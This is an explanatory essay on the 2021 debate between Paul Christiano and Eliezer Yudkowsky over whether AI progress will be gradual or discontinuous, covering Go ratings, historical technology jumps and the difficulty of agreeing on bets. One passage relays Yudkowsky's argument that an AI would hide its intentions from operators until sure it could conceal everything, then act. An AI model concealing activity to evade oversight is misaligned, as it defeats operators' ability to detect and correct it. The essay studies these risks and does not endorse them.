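# Looking for near-term observations that separate gradualist and discontinuous views of AI progress

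## The two views and the 2021 attempt to test them

AI risk researchers call the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it *takeoff*. They disagree about how long it will last and how much warning will precede it. Gradualists expect AI's abilities and economic impact to rise steadily, so that weaker systems have large effects years before the most powerful ones exist. The discontinuity view is that ordinary trends may hold until AI crosses some threshold, and then its power jumps with little economic warning.

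In late 2021, a leading defender of each view tried to find out which was right. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), argued for gradualism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for discontinuity. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasts at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined them and often restated each man's position to the other. They debated the theory at length and also looked for observations that anyone could make before very powerful AI arrives and that would favour one view over the other.

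Which view is right matters for planning. Scott Alexander pointed out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that a gradual takeoff leaves time to test systems slightly below human level and to bring governments on board, while many competing firms and states deal with problems together as they arise. A sudden takeoff leaves no such time, so the safety theory has to be ready in advance.

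### Christiano's essay and its test

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposed a measurable version of the question, based on gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if GWP doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, far outside modern experience.

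Christiano's "slow" takeoff would probably count as moderate on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, which the research group AI Impacts cites. On that scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised part of the essay in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, remarked that even Christiano's version is much faster than any mainstream view.

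*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a numerical example. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. Set human output at 1. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output also reaches 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to make that a full doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, although AI went from about one percent of the economy to three quarters of it in five years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI output was half of human output. AI would have added only about 50 percent to the total over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

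Christiano's argument for expecting the four-year doubling first, as Yudkowsky quotes it in the chat log of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with almost as much economic growth and military capability. Christiano also expects people to see powerful AI coming and to invest heavily in competing to build it. If a project can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collecting six months of enormous profits. He thinks sudden leaps do happen, but mostly in neglected fields, where a large laboratory can overtake a few individual programmers. In a crowded, well-funded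 industry, competitors have already made the easy gains.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. In the live debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he argued that if human researchers double the quality of AI in about a year, machines overtake them as the main source of AI progress once machines can also do it in about a year. They don't need to be able to do it in ten seconds. A week later, in a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he gave the sequence he had in mind for successive doublings of AI output: 1 year, 1 year, 1 year, 1 year, and then, once AI takes over the work, 6 months, 3 months and so on.

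Each interval is half the one before, so together they total twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …). This too ends in an explosion, within about a year of the handover, but Christiano denies that it could begin without a run-up. The sequence comes from a simplified model in which AI researchers replace human ones outright. He thought it more likely that humans and AI together would outpace AI alone for some time. The most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible was a version of the model in which earlier systems had no effect on the physical economy, and he considered it rather unlikely.

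### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky read the essay on September 14, 2021, and typed his objections into a chat channel as he went. He expected world output to keep growing about 5 percent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone, with no period of 30 percent or 3,000 percent growth first. He did not dispute that a slightly worse AI would come first, only that it must come years earlier and must already matter a great deal.

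He wrote that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the final system's ability, and that 95 percent of the technology need not produce even 10 percent of the impact. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and did a tenth of its transactions. A system's incentives could also create a jump. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of its activity from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because they would still catch it, but one certain it could hide everything could act.

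Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. The neutron multiplication factor is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the previous one. With a factor of 0.999, fewer than one neutron in ten thousand remains after 10,000 generations; with a factor of 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. A tiny change in design can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why the step from mediocre to excellent self-improvement should take five years instead of five days. Alexander found the comparison hard to follow because he saw no equivalent of neutron loss in AI and thought that any system that can consistently improve itself is in some sense already critical. But he allowed that each breakthrough might be harder to find than the last, which would have a similar effect to neutron loss. The analogy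 doesn't show whether AI development has such a threshold or where it would be.

Yudkowsky answered the argument from competition with his own view of how inventions come about. He thought that investors spread their money across a broad field, and that the decisive prototype often appears where nobody else was trying quite the same thing. His examples were the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile. Christiano's forecast, he argued, requires the path to powerful AI to be common knowledge and many firms to be spending heavily on exactly that path. Yudkowsky could imagine this happening, and even granted that the first route to such AI might lie in a heavily funded area, but he saw no grounds for assuming it.

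He also expected regulation to keep useful AI out of the economy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that did it in an hour would change little. Flawless machine translation would not remove legal barriers to trade and migration. Governments that restrict house-building would restrict building by robots too. In his view, many such bottlenecks keep world output on trend until an AI becomes strong enough to bypass them all.

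Christiano and Cotra replied that housing and healthcare are the wrong places to look. They expected early growth in industries that face few such barriers and do not deal with the public: chip design, data centres, factories, logistics, and research on hardware and software. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying that if the whole cycle of chip manufacture used much more effective AI labour, that would be a more material part of a runaway process than he usually envisioned. His objection therefore applies more to total GWP than to measures of the AI industry itself, and someone could hold the discontinuity view while expecting that industry to grow very large.

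### The argument from human origins

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence can increase abruptly is the human species. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10 percent of the impact on their environment. Natural selection added relatively few genes, so the difference in brain design between the two species cannot be large. Yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other hominids could also build nuclear plants. He concluded that a small modification to a mind can make it much more general all at once, and that AI developers may find such a modification.

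Alexander translated the example into years of AI history, a comparison he called very forced. If the relevant evolution began 500 million years ago and AI research began in 1955, the seven million years that separate humans from chimp-like ancestors correspond to about one year of AI history. An AI at the level of a chimp would hardly double GWP, so a takeoff on that schedule would count as fast.

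Christiano had anticipated the example in 2018. He wrote that evolution was not selecting chimps for science, technology or the accumulation of culture, and that a quantity nobody is optimising can change abruptly when it starts to matter. AI developers, by contrast, will be optimising for usefulness from the start. Alexander compared evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department, then sees its sales leap when it opens one. A firm that cared about profit would have opened one earlier. Yudkowsky accepted that the difference in selection should change the shape of the curve, but denied that it gives any reason to think the new curve is smooth. He seems right on this point. Christiano's answer weakens the inference from apes to AI, but the positive case for gradualism still has to come from the record of other technologies.

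In the September 21 conversation, Cotra asked what would follow if the step from chimp to human had come mostly from bigger brains. Yudkowsky said that it would change his view of takeoff, because more effort would then predictably produce more intelligence. Christiano thought that size, or changes that accompany it, accounted for most of the step. Yudkowsky objected that elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as human ones, and that a given addition to the brain uses a smaller share of a large animal's energy. If size were enough, he argued, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first. He concluded that hominids must have had better algorithms, which made extra neurons worth the energy they used.

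Cotra pointed out that this argument supports an algorithmic advance somewhere between dinosaurs and humans but provides little evidence about one between chimps and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require the later advance in the same way, though he still expected many changes to brain circuitry while hominid brains were growing. Christiano added that chimps are already exceptional among animals and that brain size had been accelerating in both primates and birds, so any threshold lies well before the human lineage. He extrapolated from the effect of brain size among living people to estimate that a chimp is about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly false, but neither man had data at hand to settle it.

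The discussion of biology did suggest one possible test. Yudkowsky said that if language models like OpenAI's GPT, which predict text, stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture to get much further, he would count that as evidence for a qualitative difference between humans and their ape ancestors. Christiano objected that small design changes happen all the time, and the two could not easily agree on which changes would count.

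### What both sides accept

The forecasts overlapped more than the tone of the argument suggested. Cotra recalled Yudkowsky saying that AI could go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours if this happened in the middle of a *foom* (his word for runaway self-improvement), or in a couple of years if it was more like the scaling-up of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Christiano also expects it to take roughly a couple of years. Cotra asked how each would spread his probability between two hours and two years. She understood Christiano to be ruling out the short end and to think the long end likely, while Yudkowsky had no firm opinion anywhere along the range.

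Both men agreed that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to foom in two hours, but they disagreed about how long before. Christiano guessed that the time the best AI of the day would need to foom might halve every year. Two years is about 17,500 hours, so roughly thirteen halvings separate the ends of Cotra's range. At one halving a year, the slower system would arrive about thirteen years before the faster one and would have gone through its own takeoff long before the faster one arrived.

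Yudkowsky doubted that any such graph exists. He thought a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would not foom even if it ran for a billion times longer, so its time to foom is effectively infinite. At some threshold that time becomes finite. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expects it to drop straight to something fairly small, while Christiano expects it to drop to something large and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. Nobody can measure time to foom on present systems, which partly explains why the participants had to look for indirect signs.

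Neither man was certain of his view. According to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. His gradualism also didn't make him optimistic about safety. He thought it fairly likely, perhaps 50 percent, that the state of alignment would look bad to him in the final stage. Both men expected AI to keep looking much like other technologies in the near future, and each thought the ending he predicted was the natural continuation of that.

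### The conversations and the demand for predictions

The exchanges were part of a longer series listed in MIRI (2021). The series began on September 5 with conversations between Yudkowsky and Ngo, who doubted Yudkowsky's account of why alignment is hard. The discussion of Christiano's essay followed on September 14 and 15, and Cotra joined on September 20. Carl Shulman, who had worked on AI forecasting for many years, talked with Yudkowsky about trend lines and economic impact on September 21 and 22. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky then continued their discussion until September 24, turning to concrete forecasts. A larger group debated technological forecasting in general until October 2. Christiano and Yudkowsky held a last conversation, on near-term predictions and human intelligence, between October 19 and November 27.

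Bensinger edited the logs and began posting them in November 2021 as *2021 MIRI Conversations* (Bensinger 2021), on MIRI's blog and on forums such as LessWrong. Readers argued over them in the comments, where Christiano and Yudkowsky also continued their dispute. In February 2022 MIRI published the transcript of their last conversation, and they recorded a bet on whether AI would soon reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Participants in the logs use "Paulverse" for a world that develops as Christiano expects and "Eliezerverse" for one that develops as Yudkowsky expects.

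Christiano asked Yudkowsky for predictions in response to an accusation. At the end of his comments on the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the people persuaded by such arguments were the same people who had been unprepared for AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. He mainly meant the audience of the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated takeoff in 2008, and he expected them to keep being surprised. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they implied anything about 2015 to 2020, had been more wrong than right. He offered to put bets about 2025 on record so that nobody could reinterpret the result afterwards. If Yudkowsky wanted to claim later that events had vindicated him, Christiano wrote, he had to "say something in advance about what you expect to happen".

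A week later he told Yudkowsky that they could either weigh the arguments on their merits or compare track records. He said that neither of them could claim the better record unless their methods gave different forecasts for something short of the end. He invited Yudkowsky to name any topic, and said that he would extrapolate trends in every case.

Yudkowsky replied that he did not think he knew much about the period before the end. His confident claims were about what happens once AI is well past human level. He also distrusted the scoring, because after any surprise someone can find a chart on which the event was on trend. Christiano and colleagues record him asking whether Christiano had said anywhere on the record, beforehand, that AlphaGo was going to win.

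## Why past breakthroughs did not settle the question

DeepMind's AlphaGo was a natural case to argue about, because people had tracked the strength of Go programs for decades. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Its developers, Silver, Huang and colleagues, wrote in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. A few months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

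Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a clear break in the trend. The wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that although AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI technology, its precursors would not form a smooth line on a graph of Go strength. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and on September 21, 2021, he tried to calculate its size.

### The size of the jump in Go

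The calculation measures differences in Go strength in handicap stones and Elo points. Handicap stones are extra stones that a weaker player starts with on the board, and each one corresponds to about one amateur rank, or *dan*. Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, are used to estimate a player's chance of winning. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

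Christiano took his baseline from Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report written before AlphaGo existed. It found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, with better hardware responsible for roughly half of that. Progress was uneven. In one competition, programs played strong teenagers with a handicap in the program's favour. The handicap they needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but did not fall at all during another three years.

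Christiano's estimate changes over the course of the log he published with colleagues. He first measured progress in handicap stones, a unit of playing strength in Go. The best programs of 2012 played at about 4 or 5 amateur dan. DeepMind estimated that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was 4 to 5 stones stronger, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. That is close to a stone a year. Christiano put the best humans only one or two stones above that version of AlphaGo, so he did not regard beating them as a big discontinuity.

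Most of the jump came later, with AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017 and which Christiano calls AlphaZero. It was about eight stones stronger again. He then estimated that DeepMind was 7 to 10 stones above the trend. He attributed about three of those stones to compute and suggested that DeepMind was perhaps six years ahead of schedule. He suspected that DeepMind's rating method exaggerated the margin, but said he would still accept a margin of five stones.

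After Yudkowsky questioned the use of stones, Christiano redid the calculation in Elo. DeepMind counted 230 Elo points as one stone and rated its best system about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. Christiano thought earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year. At that rate, the improvement would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put DeepMind 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for hardware, and some more because self-play tends to overstate Elo differences at the top, leaving 7 to 9 years. In a later addition to the message, he gave 10 years as his best guess and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

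The result depends on the baseline. At 230 points a stone, progress of one stone a year is 230 points a year, not 200. At that rate, the same 3,200 points equal about 14 years of progress, which puts DeepMind nine years ahead of schedule before any deductions. But every version of the calculation puts DeepMind years ahead, and Christiano conceded that if AI's improvement of AI went the way Go did, it would happen extremely fast.

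He did not expect it to go that way, because so few people had been trying to build better Go programs. Grace's report supports him. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written nearly all the leading programs, and DeepMind then put far more engineering into the problem than anyone before. The episode therefore fits his rule that big leaps happen in neglected fields. But it fits Yudkowsky's view equally well if the decisive step towards powerful AI also comes from a neglected field.

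Even progress in Go looks gradual over a longer period. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and reached superhuman play in 2017, at least thirty years later.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in handicap stones because he considered Elo the obvious measure of playing strength. He worried that anyone who converts Elo into handicaps may have searched the past for a measure that made events look predictable, and he asked what the history of computer chess would look like in pawn handicaps. Going from a 5-dan amateur to a 9-dan professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap, and he doubted that the 2012 programs had really reached the 5-dan level.

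Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph predated AlphaGo. He was right about the baseline. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and forecast superhuman play in about four years, which was off by only a year. But progress then slowed, and anyone extending the trend in 2014 would probably have forecast a later date.

Even with a baseline drawn in advance, one still has to choose which event to compare with it. There is hardly any jump if one picks the match against Fan Hui, but a jump of about ten years if one picks the 2017 system. Christiano considered both, and the jump was larger when calculated in the unit Yudkowsky preferred.

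Grace pointed out that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by another. For example, if programmers keep doubling the speed of a chess program, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating rises linearly. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, used the steady rise of chess ratings to argue that exponential inputs can bring less than exponential improvement. Some readers replied that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality.

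In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander illustrated Yudkowsky's point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone reports a benchmark improvement in a third-tier journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Researchers who later identify the right scale will see that the growth rate was the same throughout, but nobody has that scale while the growth is happening.

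Alexander discusses a real example from the comments on an earlier post. Matthew Barnett showed that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts English text. The essayist Gwern replied that no one could have used the scores to predict which abilities would appear at which level, or that a model would be useful at one score and a toy at a slightly lower one. Gwern also thought that trends continue only because someone finds a new method when progress with the old one stalls. For example, Go programs based purely on tree search had stagnated, and in 2021 they still could not beat human champions.

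Yudkowsky called the appeal to such trend lines a shell game, because he thought gradualists were using smooth lines as evidence about the jumpy abilities people care about. Christiano thought this was bogus. He was willing to make gradualist predictions about money earned, jobs done or any benchmark in use, and Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. That is a fair answer for future forecasts, but the historical argument is still open to the objection, because how smooth a past technology looks depends on what the historian chose to plot.

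### Innovations and industries

Christiano summarised the disagreement over history by saying that he expected AI to resemble computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels "or basically anything else", and that Yudkowsky expected it to resemble nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that he could as easily have cited the Wright brothers' aeroplane as the bomb.

Yudkowsky thought the real question was whether powerful AI is more like an innovation that someone gets to work one day, or like a performance figure for an entire industry. Christiano accepted the distinction and built his case on it. He argued that innovations usually have little effect at first, which is also why so few people work on them. The Wright brothers' machine had to become much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was an industry. He thought deep learning had already had its prototypes, such as the image classifier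 AlexNet, and was now an industry growing more and more predictably.

Speed records show how progress in flight can be described as both gradual and discontinuous. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the 1903 aeroplane a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest ocean liners were averaging by 1909. If the aeroplane could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners, or perhaps not ahead at all, because its speed was a momentary maximum and theirs was an average over thousands of miles. But it could fly only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. In 1919 they could finally fly far enough to cross the ocean, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so at about four times the speed of the best liner.

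Steady improvement on two measures had produced a jump on a third, the record for crossing the Atlantic. Someone could have predicted the jump by following the progress of aeroplanes, but not from the earlier crossing records alone. Grace found the same pattern in intercontinental missiles, which have to travel very fast to reach another continent at all.

The atomic bomb is harder to reconcile with Christiano's gradualist view. He placed it closer to the sudden end than almost any other technology, but thought it fell well short of what Yudkowsky expects from AI. The Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, and he estimated that after a few more years and tens of billions more, the bomb would have been a significant but not absurd improvement in destruction per dollar. It also came from a major military spender. The United States accounted for about 35 percent of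 world munitions spending, by his figure, and the project took a couple of percent of the American share.

Yudkowsky asked sarcastically whether Christiano would dismiss the atomic bomb too. The bomb arguably had not changed the outcome of the war, Yudkowsky suggested in the same tone, and surely some graph would make it look like business as usual, such as one of destruction against the whole industry's spending instead of destruction per bomb. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) had already examined something close to that graph. It puts the bomb about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight but finds, on weak evidence, no clear gain in cost-effectiveness. For anyone worried that one project may suddenly be able to do what nobody else can, energy per unit of weight seems the more relevant measure, because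 it allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city.

### AI Impacts' study of discontinuities

The bomb was one case in a much larger AI Impacts study of how often technologies advance suddenly. The researchers collected about ninety suggested cases, partly by offering a bounty, and looked for historical data to measure each one. They expressed the size of a jump as the number of years that much progress would have taken at the previous rate.

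AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new device takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of more than 100 years large. It called a jump *robust* if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend, because a surprising data point is weak evidence of a discontinuity when the earlier data are sparse or erratic.

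The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 case studies and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, which came from 63 separate events. Ten of those events caused jumps that were both large and robust:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
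| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing (military payload) | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing (military payload) | About 500 |
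| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Of the trends studied, 32 percent contained at least one of these large robust jumps. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain them, so this is at best an upper limit for technology in general. A trend had about a one in a thousand chance of such a jump in an average year, yet the jumps made up about 14 percent of the progress measured. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

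Gradualists can point out that jumps were less common in measures closer to what people want. Grace separated these from product features that are good to have but are not the main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. Many of the spectacular cases were also of little use. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. This roughly fits Christiano's view, since he expects smooth progress in whatever large numbers of people are working to improve. But only three of the trends measured overall value after costs. Although none of them jumped, Grace warned that they were also the hardest to measure.

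The study also offers some support for Yudkowsky's view. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. A sudden advance may therefore be the start of a faster period. Grace described this as a quick observation that still needed checking.

The choice of curve mattered as much for the *Great Eastern* as the choice of units did for Go. AI Impacts normally assumed that a trend was linear or exponential and did not search for a better fit, which limits the influence of hindsight. But the size of British warships had been growing along a curve steeper than an exponential, one that would reach infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead instead of 400.

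The study provides little evidence about AI. Only two of its trends concern AI, image recognition and chess, and neither contains a jump of ten years. For image recognition, only two years of competition results came before AlexNet. For chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the largest jump between 1984 and 2018 was one of four years, in 2008. The group had not measured Go, though it described recent Go programs as a particularly important case to check in a list of research projects reproduced in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. Christiano's ten years would be right at the group's threshold for counting a jump.

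### Do ships and bridges bear on AI?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that any of this was relevant. In a later part of the discussion published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he imagined an algorithm, different from current approaches, that could do scientific reasoning at human level without much compute. He saw no reason to expect longer bridges or more sudden changes in ship size in a world where such an algorithm exists than in one where it doesn't. He suggested that the technologies might still have something in common, such as how easily the world yields to human ingenuity. Ngo weakly agreed and added the degree of competition among innovators as another possible common factor.

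Shulman replied that in past technology, including computer science, useful ideas have not been so concentrated that one discovery regularly outweighs the work of thousands of people. He expected AI progress to accelerate wildly once AI was improving its own hardware and software. But he thought a secret algorithm with no inferior predecessors, arriving at exactly that moment, would be a "separate, additional miracle", and he gave it a correspondingly low probability.

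Yudkowsky sided strongly with Bensinger. He compared Christiano and Shulman to observers who, when hominids first appeared, surveyed how high various species flew and calculated how surprising it would be if one left the atmosphere.

Cotra thought the study was meant to answer a more modest question than Bensinger supposed: how often does someone find an innovation that beats the previous state of the art by a wide margin when people put a lot of resources into improving a technology? For that question, AI and bridges only need to be alike in that people are trying hard to improve them. Nobody was using bridges to forecast how powerful mature AI would become, since Christiano already agreed that its effects would be enormous.

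Bensinger then asked a narrower question: how could other inventions show that the first true general AI and its immediate successors would have little impact? He said that how crude a prototype is depends on the physics of the particular technology, and that thousands of examples from other technologies should count for very little compared with what humans did once they appeared.

Shulman and Cotra have the stronger argument on the narrow point. If big leaps were frequent in heavily funded fields, that would be a reason to expect one in AI, so their rarity must be some evidence against one. How strong that evidence is depends on whether trends jump less when more people are working directly to improve them. AI Impacts had not tested this, and Grace listed it as an open question. The contrast between product features and other measures suggests that trends do jump less with more effort,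 but she had no measure of effort.

### From history to forecasts

Alexander calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". One side says AI will be slow because it is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, the other says it will be fast because it is an invention like the nuclear bomb, and there are enough comparisons for the argument to continue indefinitely. He thought Yudkowsky and Christiano were both trying hard to avoid this and that neither had entirely succeeded. Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2013 that the available analogies contradicted one another.

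Alexander leaned towards Christiano. He reasoned that if progress has been mostly gradual, with a few sudden jumps, the claim that a bigger jump than any of them is coming soon still needs its own evidence. Opinion elsewhere moved slightly towards Yudkowsky after the debate. The forecasting site Metaculus gave about a 69 percent chance of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, down about 4 percent. In a small survey on a scale from 1 for Christiano to 9 for Yudkowsky, the median answer rose from 5 to 7. These shifts measure how persuasive the arguments were, since no new fact about AI prompted them.

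Christiano had hoped that he and Yudkowsky could first reconcile their views of past technology and then find a bet about the future. When they could not agree about the history, he suggested that Yudkowsky might simply believe AI would differ from earlier technologies in ways nobody had seen yet. Christiano could accept that, but wished it led to some prediction that people could check before the end. Yudkowsky likewise wanted Christiano to make a bold forecast for the next few years that no ordinary superforecaster (someone with a measured record of unusual accuracy) would make. He promised to credit Christiano for beating such people, because that would show that Christiano's style of reasoning worked at all.

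Yudkowsky had reason to distrust after-the-fact explanations, including his own. He has said that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he lost money betting against the speed of its progress. A forecast written in advance must specify the measure, the baseline and the date. For Go, the jump had been either almost zero or ten years, depending on those choices.

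## How a bet could separate the views, and why few were made

An outcome can favour one view over the other only if the two views gave it different probabilities. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability one view gave the outcome divided by the probability the other gave it, and it measures how strongly the outcome favours the first view. An observer multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio. If Christiano gave an event 60 percent and Yudkowsky gave it 30 percent, an observer who started undecided should favour Christiano two to one after it happens. A ratio of two is one *bit of credit*.

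If both men give the same probability, the likelihood ratio is one whatever happens. Suppose both say that a benchmark has a 90 percent chance of staying on trend. If it stays, the ratio is 0.9/0.9, and if it breaks, the ratio is 0.1/0.1. Even a surprising break would give no reason to favor one man's view over the other's. Yudkowsky and the superforecasters were in roughly this position before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. He recalled in the September 21 log, published by Christiano and colleagues, that they gave the program about a 20 percent chance and that he did not disagree, though he grew nervous as the match approached. The win was therefore little or no evidence that he had forecast better than they did.

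### Eight small disagreements

Most disagreements about the next few years are small, so Christiano wanted a lot of them. In a LessWrong comment, he imagined eight events, each of which he thought 4 percent likely and Yudkowsky thought 12 percent likely. He said he would gain a factor of two if none happened, and Yudkowsky would gain a factor of about 1.5 if one did.

The calculation assumes that the events are independent. Each event that fails to happen multiplies the odds in Christiano's favour by 0.96/0.88, or about 1.09, which is an eighth of a bit of evidence. If all eight fail to happen, the odds shift towards him by a factor of (0.96/0.88)⁸, almost exactly 2. If exactly one happens, it multiplies the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by 3 (0.12/0.04), and the other seven reduce that factor to 3 × (0.88/0.96)⁷, or about 1.6, slightly more than Christiano said.

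| Events that happen | Probability on Christiano's view | Probability on Yudkowsky's view | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | 2.0 for Christiano |
| One | 24% | 39% | 1.6 for Yudkowsky |
| Two or more | 4% | 25% | 6.5 for Yudkowsky |

Eight bets of this kind would not settle much. Even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were correct, there would be a 36 percent chance that none of the events happened and Christiano got the credit. An undecided observer would have to see 27 events in a row fail to happen before reaching ten-to-one odds in Christiano's favor. The bets provide weaker evidence if the events are not independent. In the extreme case, where one new method would make all eight events happen together, eight failures are no more evidence than one, a likelihood ratio of 1.09. Yudkowsky did expect new algorithms to break several trends at once occasionally, so eight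 failures would probably be stronger evidence than one but weaker than eight independent ones.

The example also shows that a view that allows many outcomes loses a little each time the dull one occurs, because it has to spread its probability among them. Christiano made this complaint when discussing Codex, the code-writing model OpenAI released in 2021. He expected its revenue to start small and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers adopted it everywhere. Christiano thought that someone with a forecast that broad should be a little surprised every time progress was boring.

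Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano could build a reputation without an opponent by publishing his view of the next five years and letting people check it. Christiano replied that he would not know what to do with the result. Suppose he listed twenty surprising events, gave each a 5 percent chance, and two happened. The result would favor him over a rival who said 20 percent for each by a factor of about 1.4, but it would favor a rival who said 10 percent over him by about 1.5. Judging his forecast this way therefore requires the rival's probabilities, which only the rival can supply.

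### Two people extending the same trends

The most persistent obstacle to a bet was that both men forecast the near future in the same way. Yudkowsky said he was willing to bet against any prediction narrow enough that his model gave him a reason to doubt it. But if Christiano predicted that computer chips would stay on trend for three more years, Yudkowsky would predict the same, because he had no special knowledge about chips. Christiano promised to extrapolate every trend, but Yudkowsky said that any superforecaster could do that, and that he could match Christiano's forecasts by asking one.

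Cotra thought Yudkowsky's forecasts had to differ from those of superforecasters at some point, because he expected a very different outcome than they did, possibly quite soon. She asked whether he would disagree with them about anything before 2030, such as how much AI would speed up programmers or how large a model someone would train. He said he would in the terminal phase, but for the years before that, he found it hard to know anything specific that superforecasters did not.

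Christiano tried to get around this by offering to bet against the superforecasters. He expected to beat them on most questions about machine learning, including benchmark scores, the size of the industry, the largest language model anyone would train, and the economic impact of a system like Codex. Yudkowsky could look up their forecasts and take their side. Shulman pointed out that Metaculus was running an AI tournament with suitable questions.

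Yudkowsky found this more interesting than any other offer, but he would not promise to accept. In the next day's discussion, published by Christiano and colleagues, he explained that he needed Christiano to differ from the superforecasters in a direction that Yudkowsky did not. He also pointed out that the superforecasters had been wrong about AlphaGo and that Christiano knew the field. Beating them would earn Christiano the promised credit without showing that Yudkowsky's own view was wrong.

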